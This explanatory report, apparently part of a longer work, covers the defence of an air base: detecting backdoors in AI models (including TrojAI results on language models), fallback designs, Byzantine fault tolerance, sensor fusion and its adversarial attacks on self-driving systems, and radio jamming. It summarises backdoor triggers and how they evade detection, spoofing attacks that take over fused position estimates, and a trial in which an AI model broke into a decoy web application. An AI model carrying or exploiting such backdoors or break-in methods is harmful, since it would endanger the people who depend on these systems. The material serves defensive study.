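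### Looking for backdoors in finished models

Many organisations buy or download models and never see the training data, so they have to look for backdoors in the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI programme to develop ways to find these backdoors, also called trojans. Research teams submitted detection software, and evaluators ran it on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

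*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoored models. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave as a backdoor would. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful method. The table gives its best results in five of the rounds. The score is the chance that the software rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

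| Type of model | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Android app classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The two security rounds had very different results, and Reese and colleagues report more generally that a method developed for one type of model often fails on another. The perfect score for language models also has limits, because the triggers in that round were fixed phrases that worked more than 95 percent of the time. Evaluators later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that included less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the results were close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering, detectors' scores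 typically fell by less than 0.05 on unreliable triggers. But a trigger that works only sometimes may be enough for an attacker who can send the same malicious file to thousands of computers.

Reese and colleagues expect worse problems with newer language models, because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and nobody can search all the possibilities. Models without a backdoor can also cause false alarms. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may react to a patch of grass much as a backdoored model reacts to its trigger. An attacker could exploit that reaction too, so the alarm may still be worth investigating.

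An owner who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The programme's repair methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

Digital signatures can help keep out tampered data and models. A signature lets the recipient check that a file has not changed since a known party signed it. At an air base, this check would reveal that someone had edited the library of drone sounds or swapped a model during delivery, but not that the library already contained a false recording when the supplier signed it. Records of where each file came from help the owner trace which models learned from a source that turns out to be bad. Reese and colleagues recommend such provenance checks alongside careful choice of data, filtering of inputs and continuous monitoring, because they consider no single safeguard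 sufficient. Their programme mostly tested the detection and repair of finished models, so its results don't show how much the other layers add.

### Limiting the damage

Because some attacks will get through, designers also try to limit what a compromised part can do. They can segment the air base's network, which means dividing it into sections and blocking all connections between them except the few that the base needs. This can keep a compromised office laptop from reaching the drone detector. A radar might be able to send tracks to the operations centre, for instance, while nothing in the offices can send commands to the radar.

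Updates have to cross these boundaries, and Bulusu points out that remote updates and cloud services change which parts of a machine an attacker can reach. A system that accepts only signed updates will reject one from an impostor, but it will still install a malicious update if the attacker has stolen the signing key or altered the software before the developer signed it. Installing each update on one sensor first limits the harm, though a backdoor may stay inactive throughout the trial.

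Updates also repair ordinary software flaws, and AI has made delays more dangerous. In the decoy trial described earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 usually broke into the undefended web application. Defenders can use similar models to look for flaws and write repairs, but the trial measured only break-ins, so it doesn't show which side gains more. Much depends on how fast the defender can install a repair. If both sides find a flaw on the same day, a website's owner may be able to fix it within hours, while a radar that needs three months of safety testing before any software change would remain vulnerable throughout the testing.

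If a model behaves suspiciously, its owner can roll back to an earlier version. This works only if the stored copy predates the tampering, so the owner needs to keep several versions and know which data each one learned from. An older model will also miss some newer threats. The detector that Joyce and colleagues tested performed well for 12 weeks, so going back that far might do little harm, but going back several years could do almost as much harm as the attack. The owner should be able to roll back the model without also rolling back the software around it, because old software may contain flaws that later updates fixed.

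While the owner investigates, a simpler system can take over. Bulusu mentions a design called Simplex, in which an advanced controller normally runs a machine and a simple, well-tested one takes control if the machine approaches an unsafe state. A drone defence could fall back on fixed rules about speed, height and direction, with a person confirming each target. On a critical computer, the fallback for a malware detector could be a rule that only approved programs can run.

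The fallback should not use the same training data, software or network as the main model, or one intrusion could disable both. It also needs a reliable signal for when to take over, but a backdoored model may give no such signal before the attack. The simpler fallback will usually perform worse, with more false alarms or slower decisions. An enemy who knows this could force a switch to it by making the main model look suspect just before a raid, so the crew has to practise defending the base with the fallback alone.

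## How many sensors are enough if some fail or lie?

A base needs spare sensors for the same reason it needs a fallback for its software. How many it needs depends on whether a failed sensor stops reporting or reports something false, which may happen because the sensor is broken, spoofed or hacked.

### Silence, false readings and disagreement

If up to f sensors may stop reporting, and the operations centre can tell when they do, the base needs f + 1 sensors, provided each can do the job alone. A base with three radars that each cover every approach can lose two, but if each radar covers only a third of the horizon, losing any one opens a gap. Every sensor should send a regular signal even when the sky is empty, so that the centre can distinguish a failed sensor from one that has detected nothing.

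False readings are harder to deal with than missing ones. If one sensor puts a drone 2 km away and another puts it 5 km away, the centre cannot tell which is wrong. A third sensor resolves the disagreement if only one of the three is wrong. In general, outvoting f false sensors takes 2f + 1 sensors in total. With only 2f, the false ones could all report the same wrong distance and tie the vote.

This assumes a trustworthy centre that counts the votes. Some systems have none, such as a group of interceptor drones that must agree among themselves which target to attack. A hacked drone could send different messages to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem as one of generals who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city, although some are traitors. It proves that, without signed messages, coping with f traitors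 takes at least 3f + 1 generals in total.

To see why three generals can't cope with one traitor, suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second tells him the order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow the order he received. A treacherous commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat.

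With a third lieutenant, each lieutenant can compare three reports of the order and follow the majority, or retreat if there is none. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants honestly pass on what they heard, so they compare the same three reports and make the same decision. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, and it follows that 3f generals cannot cope with f traitors. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of f of them and so cope with one traitor.

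| Problem | Number needed | For f = 1 | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors fall silent | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensors send false readings to a trusted centre | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nodes must agree without a trusted centre or signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Unforgeable signatures make agreement easier, because a computer can't invent a message from another, and one that signs two conflicting messages can be caught. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that 2f + 1 computers are then enough to tolerate f faulty ones. In a later note on that paper, Lamport explains that its signatures only had to withstand random faults, so they need much less computation than true digital signatures, which a system needs against an intelligent enemy. Even true digital signatures don't help if the enemy has spoofed a radar, because the radar will sign its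 false reading like any other.

### Combining readings that never match exactly

Working sensors rarely give identical readings, so a majority vote may find no majority. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the range between them.

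Suppose four sensors measure the distance to a drone that is really 2.4 km away, and at most one is wrong:

| Sensor | Reported distance |
|---|---|
| A | 2.0–2.6 km |
| B | 2.2–2.8 km |
| C | 2.3–3.1 km |
| D | 3.3–3.7 km |

Only the points from 2.3 to 2.6 km, where A, B and C overlap, lie in at least three intervals. The result is therefore 2.3–2.6 km, and D must be wrong because its interval lies entirely outside that range.

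An attacker who controls D can do more harm with a less obvious lie. If D reports 2.7–3.1 km, then B, C and D also overlap, from 2.7 to 2.8 km. Either A or D must be wrong, but the readings don't reveal which, so the method returns 2.3–2.8 km. The lie makes the result less precise but doesn't exclude the true distance. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the result always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong.

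Rushby also points out that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump. If D's interval starts at 2.81 km, the result ends at 2.6 km, but if it starts at 2.79 km, the result ends at 2.8 km. This 20-metre change moves the end of the result by 200 metres, which could jolt a gun or interceptor that follows it. A later method by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids such jumps by taking the (f + 1)th highest lower limit and the (f + 1)th lowest upper limit. In this example it returns 2.3–2.8 km every time, so it is steadier but less precise when D is obviously wrong.

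Three sensors are enough to keep the true value inside the combined interval when one of them is wrong, but that interval may be wider than every working sensor's own. Marzullo proved that it can't be if fewer than a third of the sensors are wrong, so it takes four sensors to tolerate one fault and keep the precision of a working sensor.

If more sensors are wrong than the designer allowed for, the method can fail without warning. Suppose the attacker controls both C and D and makes them report 2.7–3.1 km. Three intervals now overlap only from 2.7 to 2.8 km. The result looks more precise than before, but it excludes the true distance of 2.4 km and makes A, a working sensor, look faulty.

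### Tracking something that moves

To aim at a drone, the base needs its speed as well as its position, and a single sensor may not measure both. Control engineers call the full set of numbers needed to predict a system's next step its state. In the simplest model, the state x and the sensor readings y follow

x(t + 1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t),

where the matrix A describes the motion, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is whatever the attacker adds to the readings. A system is observable if honest readings over several steps determine the state completely. For a drone flying straight towards the base at constant speed, one distance sensor is enough, because two readings also give the speed. A sensor that measures only speed will never reveal the distance, however long it runs.

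*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the conditions under which a defender can recover a system's state despite s corrupted sensors. In Shoukry and Tabuada's later formulation, recovery is possible exactly when the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

The factor of two comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Suppose two states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that some set of s sensors is corrupted. Together, the two sets contain at most 2s sensors, and the readings from all the other sensors fit both states. If those other sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they are not, an attacker can construct readings that fit two different states, and no algorithm can determine which is correct.

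If one sensor is corrupted, three distance sensors pass this test because any one of them is enough. Four sensors, two for distance and two for speed, fail it because removing both distance sensors leaves only speed. An attacker could make one distance sensor report 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 km while the other correctly reports 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 km. Both sets of distances match the speed readings, so the defender can't tell which is right.

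Fawzi and colleagues also proved that no system can recover from attacks on half or more of its sensors, and that almost all systems can recover from attacks on fewer than half. "Almost all" is a technical term here that covers matrices A and C picked at random. Engineered systems are often exceptions because a sensor may give no information about part of the state, as a speed sensor gives none about distance. Collecting readings for longer doesn't raise the limit once there are as many time steps as numbers in the state (two in this example).

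### Computation and noise

Even if the readings contain enough information, finding the corrupted sensors can take a lot of computation. The obvious method is to try every possible set of corrupted sensors. There are only 45 sets to try if two of ten sensors are attacked, but about 848 million if ten of 40 are.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even checking whether a system passes the 2s test is similarly hard. But the paper gives a fast method for systems in which at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each of the basic patterns (eigenvalues) that make up the motion. In the drone example, this means having 2s + 1 distance sensors. An air base with a handful of sensors could try every set, so the difficulty matters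 more for large networks such as power grids.

A common shortcut is to find the state that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that disagree with it. This is fast but works only under stricter conditions. If one sensor responds ten times as strongly as two others, a false reading from it can outweigh both.

Noise weakens the guarantee further because it makes even uncorrupted sensors disagree. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for a defender with p sensors, k of which an attacker controls. The algorithm tracks the state separately with every set of p − k sensors and looks for a set whose disagreements are no larger than noise would explain. The chosen set may still include a corrupted sensor, but only one whose false readings have done little damage.

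Over a long enough period, the average error is almost certainly no worse than the defender would get from the least accurate set of p − k honest sensors. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could make k sensors output zeros. However, the guarantee applies only to the average error and requires many readings. A base with seconds to respond may not collect enough, and one large error at the moment of firing could matter more than the average.

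An estimate may also get worse gradually while a safety guarantee based on it fails all at once, as *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out in its study of automated control of mobile-phone networks. If a gun may fire only at objects more than 500 metres from the runway, a 20-metre error can be harmless at 600 metres and disastrous at 510.

Extra checks on sensor readings can limit or expose attacks. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) shows that authenticating sensor messages only some of the time can limit an attacker who wants to stay hidden, even one who knows when the checks will happen. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) add small control inputs to a drone's flight, chosen to make false readings diverge from true ones. The method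 exposed attacks on satellite navigation and lidar in simulation. It needs some sensors that the defender trusts, and it suits the defender's own interceptors better than an enemy drone, which the defender can't steer.

### Failures with a shared cause

Extra sensors help most when they fail independently. If three sensors each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

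Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops all three. This is a common-cause failure, and it happens 1 percent of the time. Each sensor also fails independently about 9 percent of the time, so the chance of losing all three is roughly

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³ ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percent. That is about eleven times the figure for independent sensors, although each sensor is exactly as reliable as before.

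Adding more sensors hardly helps. A fourth would cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent if all failures were independent, but only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent with the shared cause. Even a hundred sensors could not bring the risk below 1 percent. Halving the probability of the shared cause, for instance with a second power supply, would reduce the risk with three sensors to about 0.6 percent.

If a power cut stops all three sensors reporting, the crew will notice. But a faulty software update could make all three report the same wrong position, and a voting system would accept it because they agree.

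To reduce shared causes of failure, a designer can combine sensors that use different physics, buy them from different suppliers, place them at different sites, and give them separate power and software. Each measure protects against a different problem. Two brands of radar may survive a flaw in one supplier's software, but if they share a generator, its failure can still stop both. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed weaknesses in sensor hardware and found that most modern sensors, including ones that look unrelated, need similar amplifiers, filters, converters and power supplies, all of which can respond to signals they were not designed for. They conclude that combining several sensors does not fully protect against attacks that exploit this.

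Variety also makes the 2s test harder to pass. Three identical radars can each locate a drone alone, but a camera usually gives only its direction. If a base has a radar, a camera and a microphone, removing two of them may leave it unable to locate the drone. Two cameras some distance apart can locate it together, so the base would need both to replace one radar.

### Which assumptions an enemy breaks first

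The weakest assumption is usually the limit on how many sensors the enemy can corrupt. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, justify this limit by the attacker's limited resources and the distance between sensors. That is reasonable if the attacker has to break into each sensor separately. But someone who finds a flaw in one radar may be able to use it against every radar of the same model with little extra effort, so a system designed to tolerate one corrupted sensor could face four.

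An enemy can also attack the trusted computer that counts the sensors' votes. If the enemy corrupts it, the number of sensors no longer matters. For systems in which the nodes decide among themselves, Lamport and colleagues assume that the recipient knows who sent each message and that every message arrives unaltered, but jamming breaks the second assumption.

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same while the defender collects readings, arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. This is plausible for hacking, but an attacker who interferes from outside might switch quickly between sensors. Marzullo allows for sensors that fail and recover, but f then has to cover every sensor that fails at any time while the system collects its readings.

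Delayed messages remain a separate danger, because estimators built to tolerate false sensor values do not cover attacks on timing, as Bulusu notes.

A designer can account for shared causes in the 2s test by listing the events that could corrupt sensors instead of counting sensors. Suppose a base has a radar and a camera at its north site and the same pair at its south site. The designer wants it to survive either a malicious update to both radars or a break-in that corrupts everything at the north site, but not both at once. By the same reasoning as before, the base must still be able to locate a drone after losing every sensor that either event could corrupt. That leaves only the south camera, which gives a direction but no distance, so the base fails the test despite having four sensors. A camera at a third site would fix this if neither event could corrupt it.

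## Does combining different kinds of sensor stop deception?

Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail for the same reason, but a base still needs software that can combine their readings without letting a false one spoil the result. Voting methods count how many sensors agree, while most fusion software weights each reading by how accurate it should be at that moment. Weighting works well against ordinary noise, but it is less clear whether it also works against deception, and most of the experiments have involved self-driving cars.

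### Weighting readings by their accuracy

Suppose a car measures its position in two ways. It matches lidar scans to a map, with a typical error of 1 metre, and it receives satellite signals, with a typical error of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each reading in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. The lidar's weight is

(1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 0.9,

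and the satellite receiver's is 0.1. If an attacker shifts the satellite position by 10 metres, the combined estimate moves by only 1 metre.

If heavy rain raises the lidar's error to 9 metres, the weights reverse, and the same 10-metre shift moves the estimate by 9 metres. The software relies on each sensor's stated error, so an attacker can also give a false signal more weight by making it look unusually precise.

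Vehicles usually combine readings with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and a figure for its uncertainty. The filter predicts the next position from motion sensors, then moves the prediction towards each new reading by the fraction

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance (squared typical error) of the prediction and R is that of the reading. Many filters also reject a reading if it differs from the prediction by more than about two standard deviations, or 1.96 × √(P + R).

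This basic consistency check becomes weaker when the prediction is uncertain, because the test accepts bigger discrepancies and the filter gives them more weight. For example, if a satellite receiver has a typical error of 1 metre and the prediction is accurate to 0.1 metres, the largest false reading that passes the test moves the estimate by about 2 centimetres. If the prediction is accurate only to 1 metre, the largest false reading that passes moves the estimate by 1.4 metres, about 70 times as far.

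### Taking over a fused position

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied this weakness in Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo combines satellite positions, lidar matching and motion sensors to estimate its position, normally to within about 5 centimetres. For each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive, the researchers searched for the false satellite positions that would push this estimate furthest. An error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road.

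In artificial data without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 8 centimetres. In the real recording, attacks moved it by less than 0.9 metres in 76 percent of the stretches, but by more than 2 metres in 14 percent. In that 14 percent, the error grew exponentially until the filter rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers and followed the false satellite signal instead.

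Takeovers mostly happened when the filter and the lidar matching were both unusually uncertain. The error also grew exponentially in noise-free data when the researchers removed the lidar positions. An attacker who can blind one sensor may therefore not need to wait for it to become unreliable.

The researchers then used six recorded drives to simulate an attacker who looks for such moments. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, the attacker pushed the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91 percent. A real attacker would not know the best settings in advance, but settings chosen from other drives still succeeded 84 and 81 percent of the time on average. Random false positions, tried on only one drive, succeeded 3.7 and 0.2 percent of the time, so Apollo's fusion resisted careless spoofing far better than an adaptive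 attack.

These results come from recordings and a simulator, not from a real car receiving false signals. The attacker also has to follow the car and measure its position precisely. When Shen and colleagues tripled the expected errors in the attack, its success rate on one drive fell from 98 to 84 percent for making the car leave the road and from 97 to 74 percent for making it enter the oncoming lane.

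### Early and late fusion

Detecting objects requires a different kind of fusion, because a camera produces an image and a lidar produces a cloud of points. In late fusion, a separate neural network for each sensor lists the objects it detects, and the software then merges the lists. In early fusion, the software combines the raw data, or features extracted from them, before detecting objects.

Early fusion can be more accurate than late fusion because one network learns how the two kinds of data relate. But it needs more computation and requires the sensors to be precisely aligned, according to *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). Late fusion is easier to debug, and engineers can write its rules by hand.

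A system that combines sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 10 percent of drones and mistakes 2 percent of birds for drones, independently of the others. The table shows how three simple rules perform normally and when an attacker makes one sensor either report nothing or report every bird as a drone.

| Report a drone if it is detected by | Drones missed normally | Drones missed if one sensor reports nothing | Birds reported normally | Birds reported if one sensor reports them all |
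|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 10% | 4% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 100% | 0.04% | 2% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 19% | 0.1% | 4% |

With the "either" rule, an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide a drone but only one to fake a drone. The "both" rule reverses this. An enemy who wants to waste the base's interceptors would therefore prefer to face the "either" rule, and one who wants to get a drone through would prefer the "both" rule. The two-of-three rule limits both kinds of deception but needs a third sensor. Early fusion may have no written rule, so engineers have to test the network to find out how it handles disagreement between sensors.

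### One object that deceives two sensors

A sticker can mislead a camera but hardly affects a lidar, because it changes an object's colours and not its shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used a computer to make small changes to the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until the camera and lidar networks both missed them. They had full knowledge of the networks, which came from Apollo and another open-source driving system. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered it.

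| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded road scenes, with objects added digitally | Detected in all | Missed in 91–100%, depending on the object and networks |
| Printed cones on a miniature road, 20 positions | Detected at 19 | Missed at 18 |
| Printed cube and a real car's lidar, without a camera | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Simulated drive, 100 runs | No collisions | 100 collisions |

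Random changes of a similar size deceived both networks in only 8 percent of scenes, so the attack needed careful design. But an attacker would not always need the target's exact software, because toy cars designed for one pair of networks also deceived other pairs about 75 percent of the time.

Evidence from real sensors is more limited than evidence from digital scenes. The miniature test covered only distances equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres at full size, so it does not show whether a printed object still deceives the system from further away. Printed patches that deceive cameras often become less effective with distance. Cao and colleagues tested only late fusion with written rules, so the result for early fusion could be different.

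The defences the researchers tried helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success from 100 to 66 percent, and retraining the camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69 percent. A quick form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95 percent. They did not adapt the attack to any defence that changes the sensor data, and acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass such defences.

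They also suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, but tested neither. Adding radar alone may not solve the problem, because an object's shape also affects how it reflects radar. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhu and others in which specially designed objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

### False readings that another sensor seems to confirm

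An attacker may be able to fool a system that combines a camera with lidar by deceiving only the lidar. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this by adding false lidar points in line with a real object but at a different distance. The camera image contains an object in that direction, so it appears to support the false lidar reading. The attack compromised all three types of camera-lidar fusion tested, across five models, and needed no knowledge of the software.

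A designer could make this harder by checking size, since an object twice as far away must be twice as wide to fill the same part of an image. A second camera would help more. Suppose two cameras stand 100 metres apart and point in the same direction, and a drone is 500 metres straight ahead of one of them. The drone will appear about 11 degrees to one side in the other camera. A false drone on the same line but 1,000 metres away should appear only about 6 degrees to the side, so the second camera would expose the error.

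### How far the reviews agree

Reviews published in 2025 and 2026 differ on how much protection fusion gives. Zhang and colleagues stress that fusion can filter out a false reading. They list 34 kinds of attack on cars, ground robots and drones, and by their analysis at least 18 affect the vehicle's behaviour only if the attacked sensor dominates the fusion or is the only one in use. For example, a false lidar object may not make a car brake if the fusion gives the camera's data enough weight to override it.

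This is a good argument for fusion, but a sensor's weight can change with the conditions. The Apollo takeovers began when the lidar's output was uncertain and the system gave more weight to the satellite receiver. A tester who finds that no single sensor can dominate on a clear day still has to repeat the test in fog and at night.

Khan and colleagues are more pessimistic and treat fusion as a target. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, only seven attacked fused systems, and three of those did so through a single sensor. They complain that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion without testing it. This lack of testing is a good reason to distrust the recommendation, but it does not show that fusion fails.

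The paper's demonstration adds little evidence. The researchers pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and inserted matching points into the lidar data. The software reported the false pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This is a single illustrative result, and the false data was inserted directly into the files. The detector was PointPillars, which the paper describes elsewhere as working from lidar data, so the false camera image may have made no difference.

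Xiao and colleagues see both strengths and limits in fusion. Li and colleagues list the fragility of fused perception among the problems researchers have overlooked.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different attackers. Fusion can stop many simple attacks on one sensor if the others are accurate at the time. It protects much less well against an attacker who understands how it works and can choose when to attack.

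### Checking sensors against each other

In the Apollo attack, the filter compared each lidar position with an estimate that the false satellite signal had already shifted. A separate check that compared the lidar and satellite positions directly would still reveal the disagreement after a takeover, although it could not show which sensor was wrong.

Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera that detects lane markings as an independent check, because the attack pushes the car out of its lane. But the camera could raise a false alarm when the car changes lanes on purpose or the markings are worn, and attackers can deceive lane detection too. Even with a perfect alarm, the car would have no reliable estimate of its position and might have to stop in the middle of a motorway.

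Working sensors also disagree for harmless reasons, such as fog, which affects cameras more than radar. A useful check therefore has to estimate what each sensor can detect in current conditions. Otherwise it will either raise too many alarms or have to ignore large discrepancies.

*SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) describes a system that compares radar tracks with the positions that aircraft broadcast and with mobile-phone signals. A radar track without a matching broadcast would trigger a warning. At an air base, the warning would not distinguish a false radar echo from a hostile drone, which is also unlikely to broadcast its position.

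They simulated radar spoofing against two tracking methods but did not test this fusion. A nearest-neighbour tracker matches each track to one nearby detection, while a probabilistic tracker moves each track towards a weighted average of all plausible detections. If a real detection and a false one are 100 metres apart and seem equally likely, averaging puts the track 50 metres from the real position. Choosing one gives either the right position or an error of 100 metres.

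| Simulated false signal | Error with nearest-neighbour tracker | Error with probabilistic tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Position that gradually drifts from the truth | 77 m | 66 m |
| Extra detections of drones that do not exist | 66 m | 77 m |
| Mirror image of the real path | 72 m | 75 m |

Neither tracker did best against every false signal. Le and Le give no comparable error without spoofing, so the table does not show how much of each error the attack caused. They report an overall average of 76 metres, but the six results average 72. The benchmark is more useful as a way to set up such tests than as evidence for either tracker.

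### Preparing for a missing or false sensor

A fusion network trained only on complete data may come to depend on one sensor and perform badly without it. To prevent this, designers can blank out a randomly chosen sensor during training, so the network has to learn to use whatever remains. This prepares it for a sensor that has failed or been destroyed, but does not teach it to recognise false readings, which it must do before it can ignore them. Training on false readings may help, but probably less against kinds of deception that the training left out.

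With late fusion, the software can also change its rule when a sensor is known to have failed. Suppose the two-of-three system in the earlier example loses a sensor. If it still requires two detections, it misses 19 percent of drones. If it accepts a detection from either remaining sensor, it misses only 1 percent but reports 4 percent of birds as drones. A sensor known to have failed therefore does much less harm than one that seems to work but reports nothing.

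Like other majority votes, the two-of-three rule guarantees the right answer if only one sensor is wrong. The guarantee fails if one object deceives two sensors, as the altered traffic cone did.

Proving anything about the neural networks themselves is harder. Cao and colleagues noted in 2021 that certified defences covered small digital changes to two-dimensional images, and that extending them to three-dimensional objects or physical attacks was an open problem. A certificate for a camera network would not cover a false lidar reading, so a guarantee for early fusion has to assume limits on what the attacker can do to each sensor's data.

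### From cars to air defence

The same weighting arithmetic applies to any combination of sensors. A base that combines a radar with cameras may rely more on the radar in fog and more on the cameras when the radar is jammed. An enemy could therefore degrade one sensor and then deceive the other. The Apollo results make this a reasonable concern, but they do not show how often such an attack would work against a military system.

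A base has some advantages over a car. It does not move, so it does not need satellite positioning, although its interceptor drones may. Its sensors can be hundreds of metres apart, so an object has to deceive them from several directions. An enemy also gets less feedback. Someone following a car can see it drift out of its lane, but an enemy may not learn how a base has interpreted a false signal until the base launches an interceptor.

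The published success rates are also a poor guide to air defence because its sensors work over much longer distances than car sensors, and a base may use radar, infrared cameras, microphones and radio receivers where a car uses lidar. Khan and colleagues' review excludes drones and other robots, partly because their sensors and software differ so much from those of cars. None of the experiments described here tested a complete air-defence system. In a realistic trial, testers would have to deceive each sensor while another was jammed or working in bad weather, then count the drones that got through and the false targets the base fired at.

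## What keeps a system working when its radio and satellite signals are jammed?

An air base can connect its fixed sensors to the operations centre by cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. But an interceptor drone usually receives its orders by radio and works out its position from satellite signals. An enemy who jams either signal can make the drone miss even when every sensor at the base is working.

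### Distance and power

Jamming acts on receivers, and a piloted drone depends on two of them, according to РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian news agency. One on the drone picks up commands and satellite signals, and one in the pilot's equipment picks up video. Losing either the commands or the video stops the pilot from flying the drone. A receiver can extract its signal only if the signal exceeds the noise by some margin, so whether jamming works depends on how strong the jamming is relative to the signal at the receiver's antenna.

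In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of jamming to wanted signal is therefore

(Pⱼ / Pₜ) × (dₜ / dⱼ)²,

where Pⱼ and Pₜ are the power of the jammer and the transmitter, and dⱼ and dₜ are their distances from the receiver. Suppose an interceptor is 8 km from its pilot and 2 km from a jammer of equal power. The jamming reaches the drone 16 times as strongly as the commands do. If the distances are the other way round, the commands are 16 times as strong as the jamming. Radio links therefore hold up best over the defender's own ground. A relay 2 km from the interceptor would help as much as a transmitter 16 times as powerful.

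Jamming can also affect the drone's receiver and the pilot's receiver differently. If the jammer is 10 km from the pilot, beyond the drone, the video signal reaching the pilot is about 1.6 times as strong as the jamming. The pilot may still see video from a drone that no longer responds to commands.

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. A jammer 20 km from a drone is 1,000 times closer, so at equal power its signal is a million times stronger when it reaches the drone.

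### Spreading, hopping and steering

Spreading a signal makes it easier to separate from interference. The transmitter turns each bit into a rapid sequence of, say, 100 pulses that follows a secret code. A receiver with the same code adds the pulses back together, while interference that doesn't match the code mostly cancels out. The jammer then needs roughly 100 times as much power, but the signal takes up 100 times as much bandwidth, or carries a hundredth of the data in the same bandwidth. Spreading therefore suits short commands better than live video, because they contain much less data.

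Frequency hopping moves the signal from channel to channel. Suppose an enemy jams 20 of 100 channels, and the radio sends each message three times on independent random hops. The message is lost only if all three hops land on jammed channels, which has a probability of

0.2³ = 0.008,

or 0.8 percent. A single transmission would be lost 20 percent of the time, so the repetition helps a great deal, but it takes three times as long. The enemy could jam all 100 channels instead, but the same total power would then be spread five times as thinly.

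If the hopping sequence is predictable, a jammer can follow it and block every transmission while jamming only one channel at a time. A good radio therefore derives its sequence from a secret key, so that capturing another radio of the same design does not reveal the next hop. Some jammers detect each transmission and jam it at once, without predicting the sequence, so the radio has to switch channels before the interference arrives.

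Both ends of a hopping link also need matching clocks. If one clock gains a millionth of a second on the other every second, two radios that hop every 10 milliseconds will be one hop apart after 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Radios can correct this over the link or take the time from navigation satellites. If they depend on the satellites, jamming the satellite signals can eventually stop the radios too, which is a common-cause failure.

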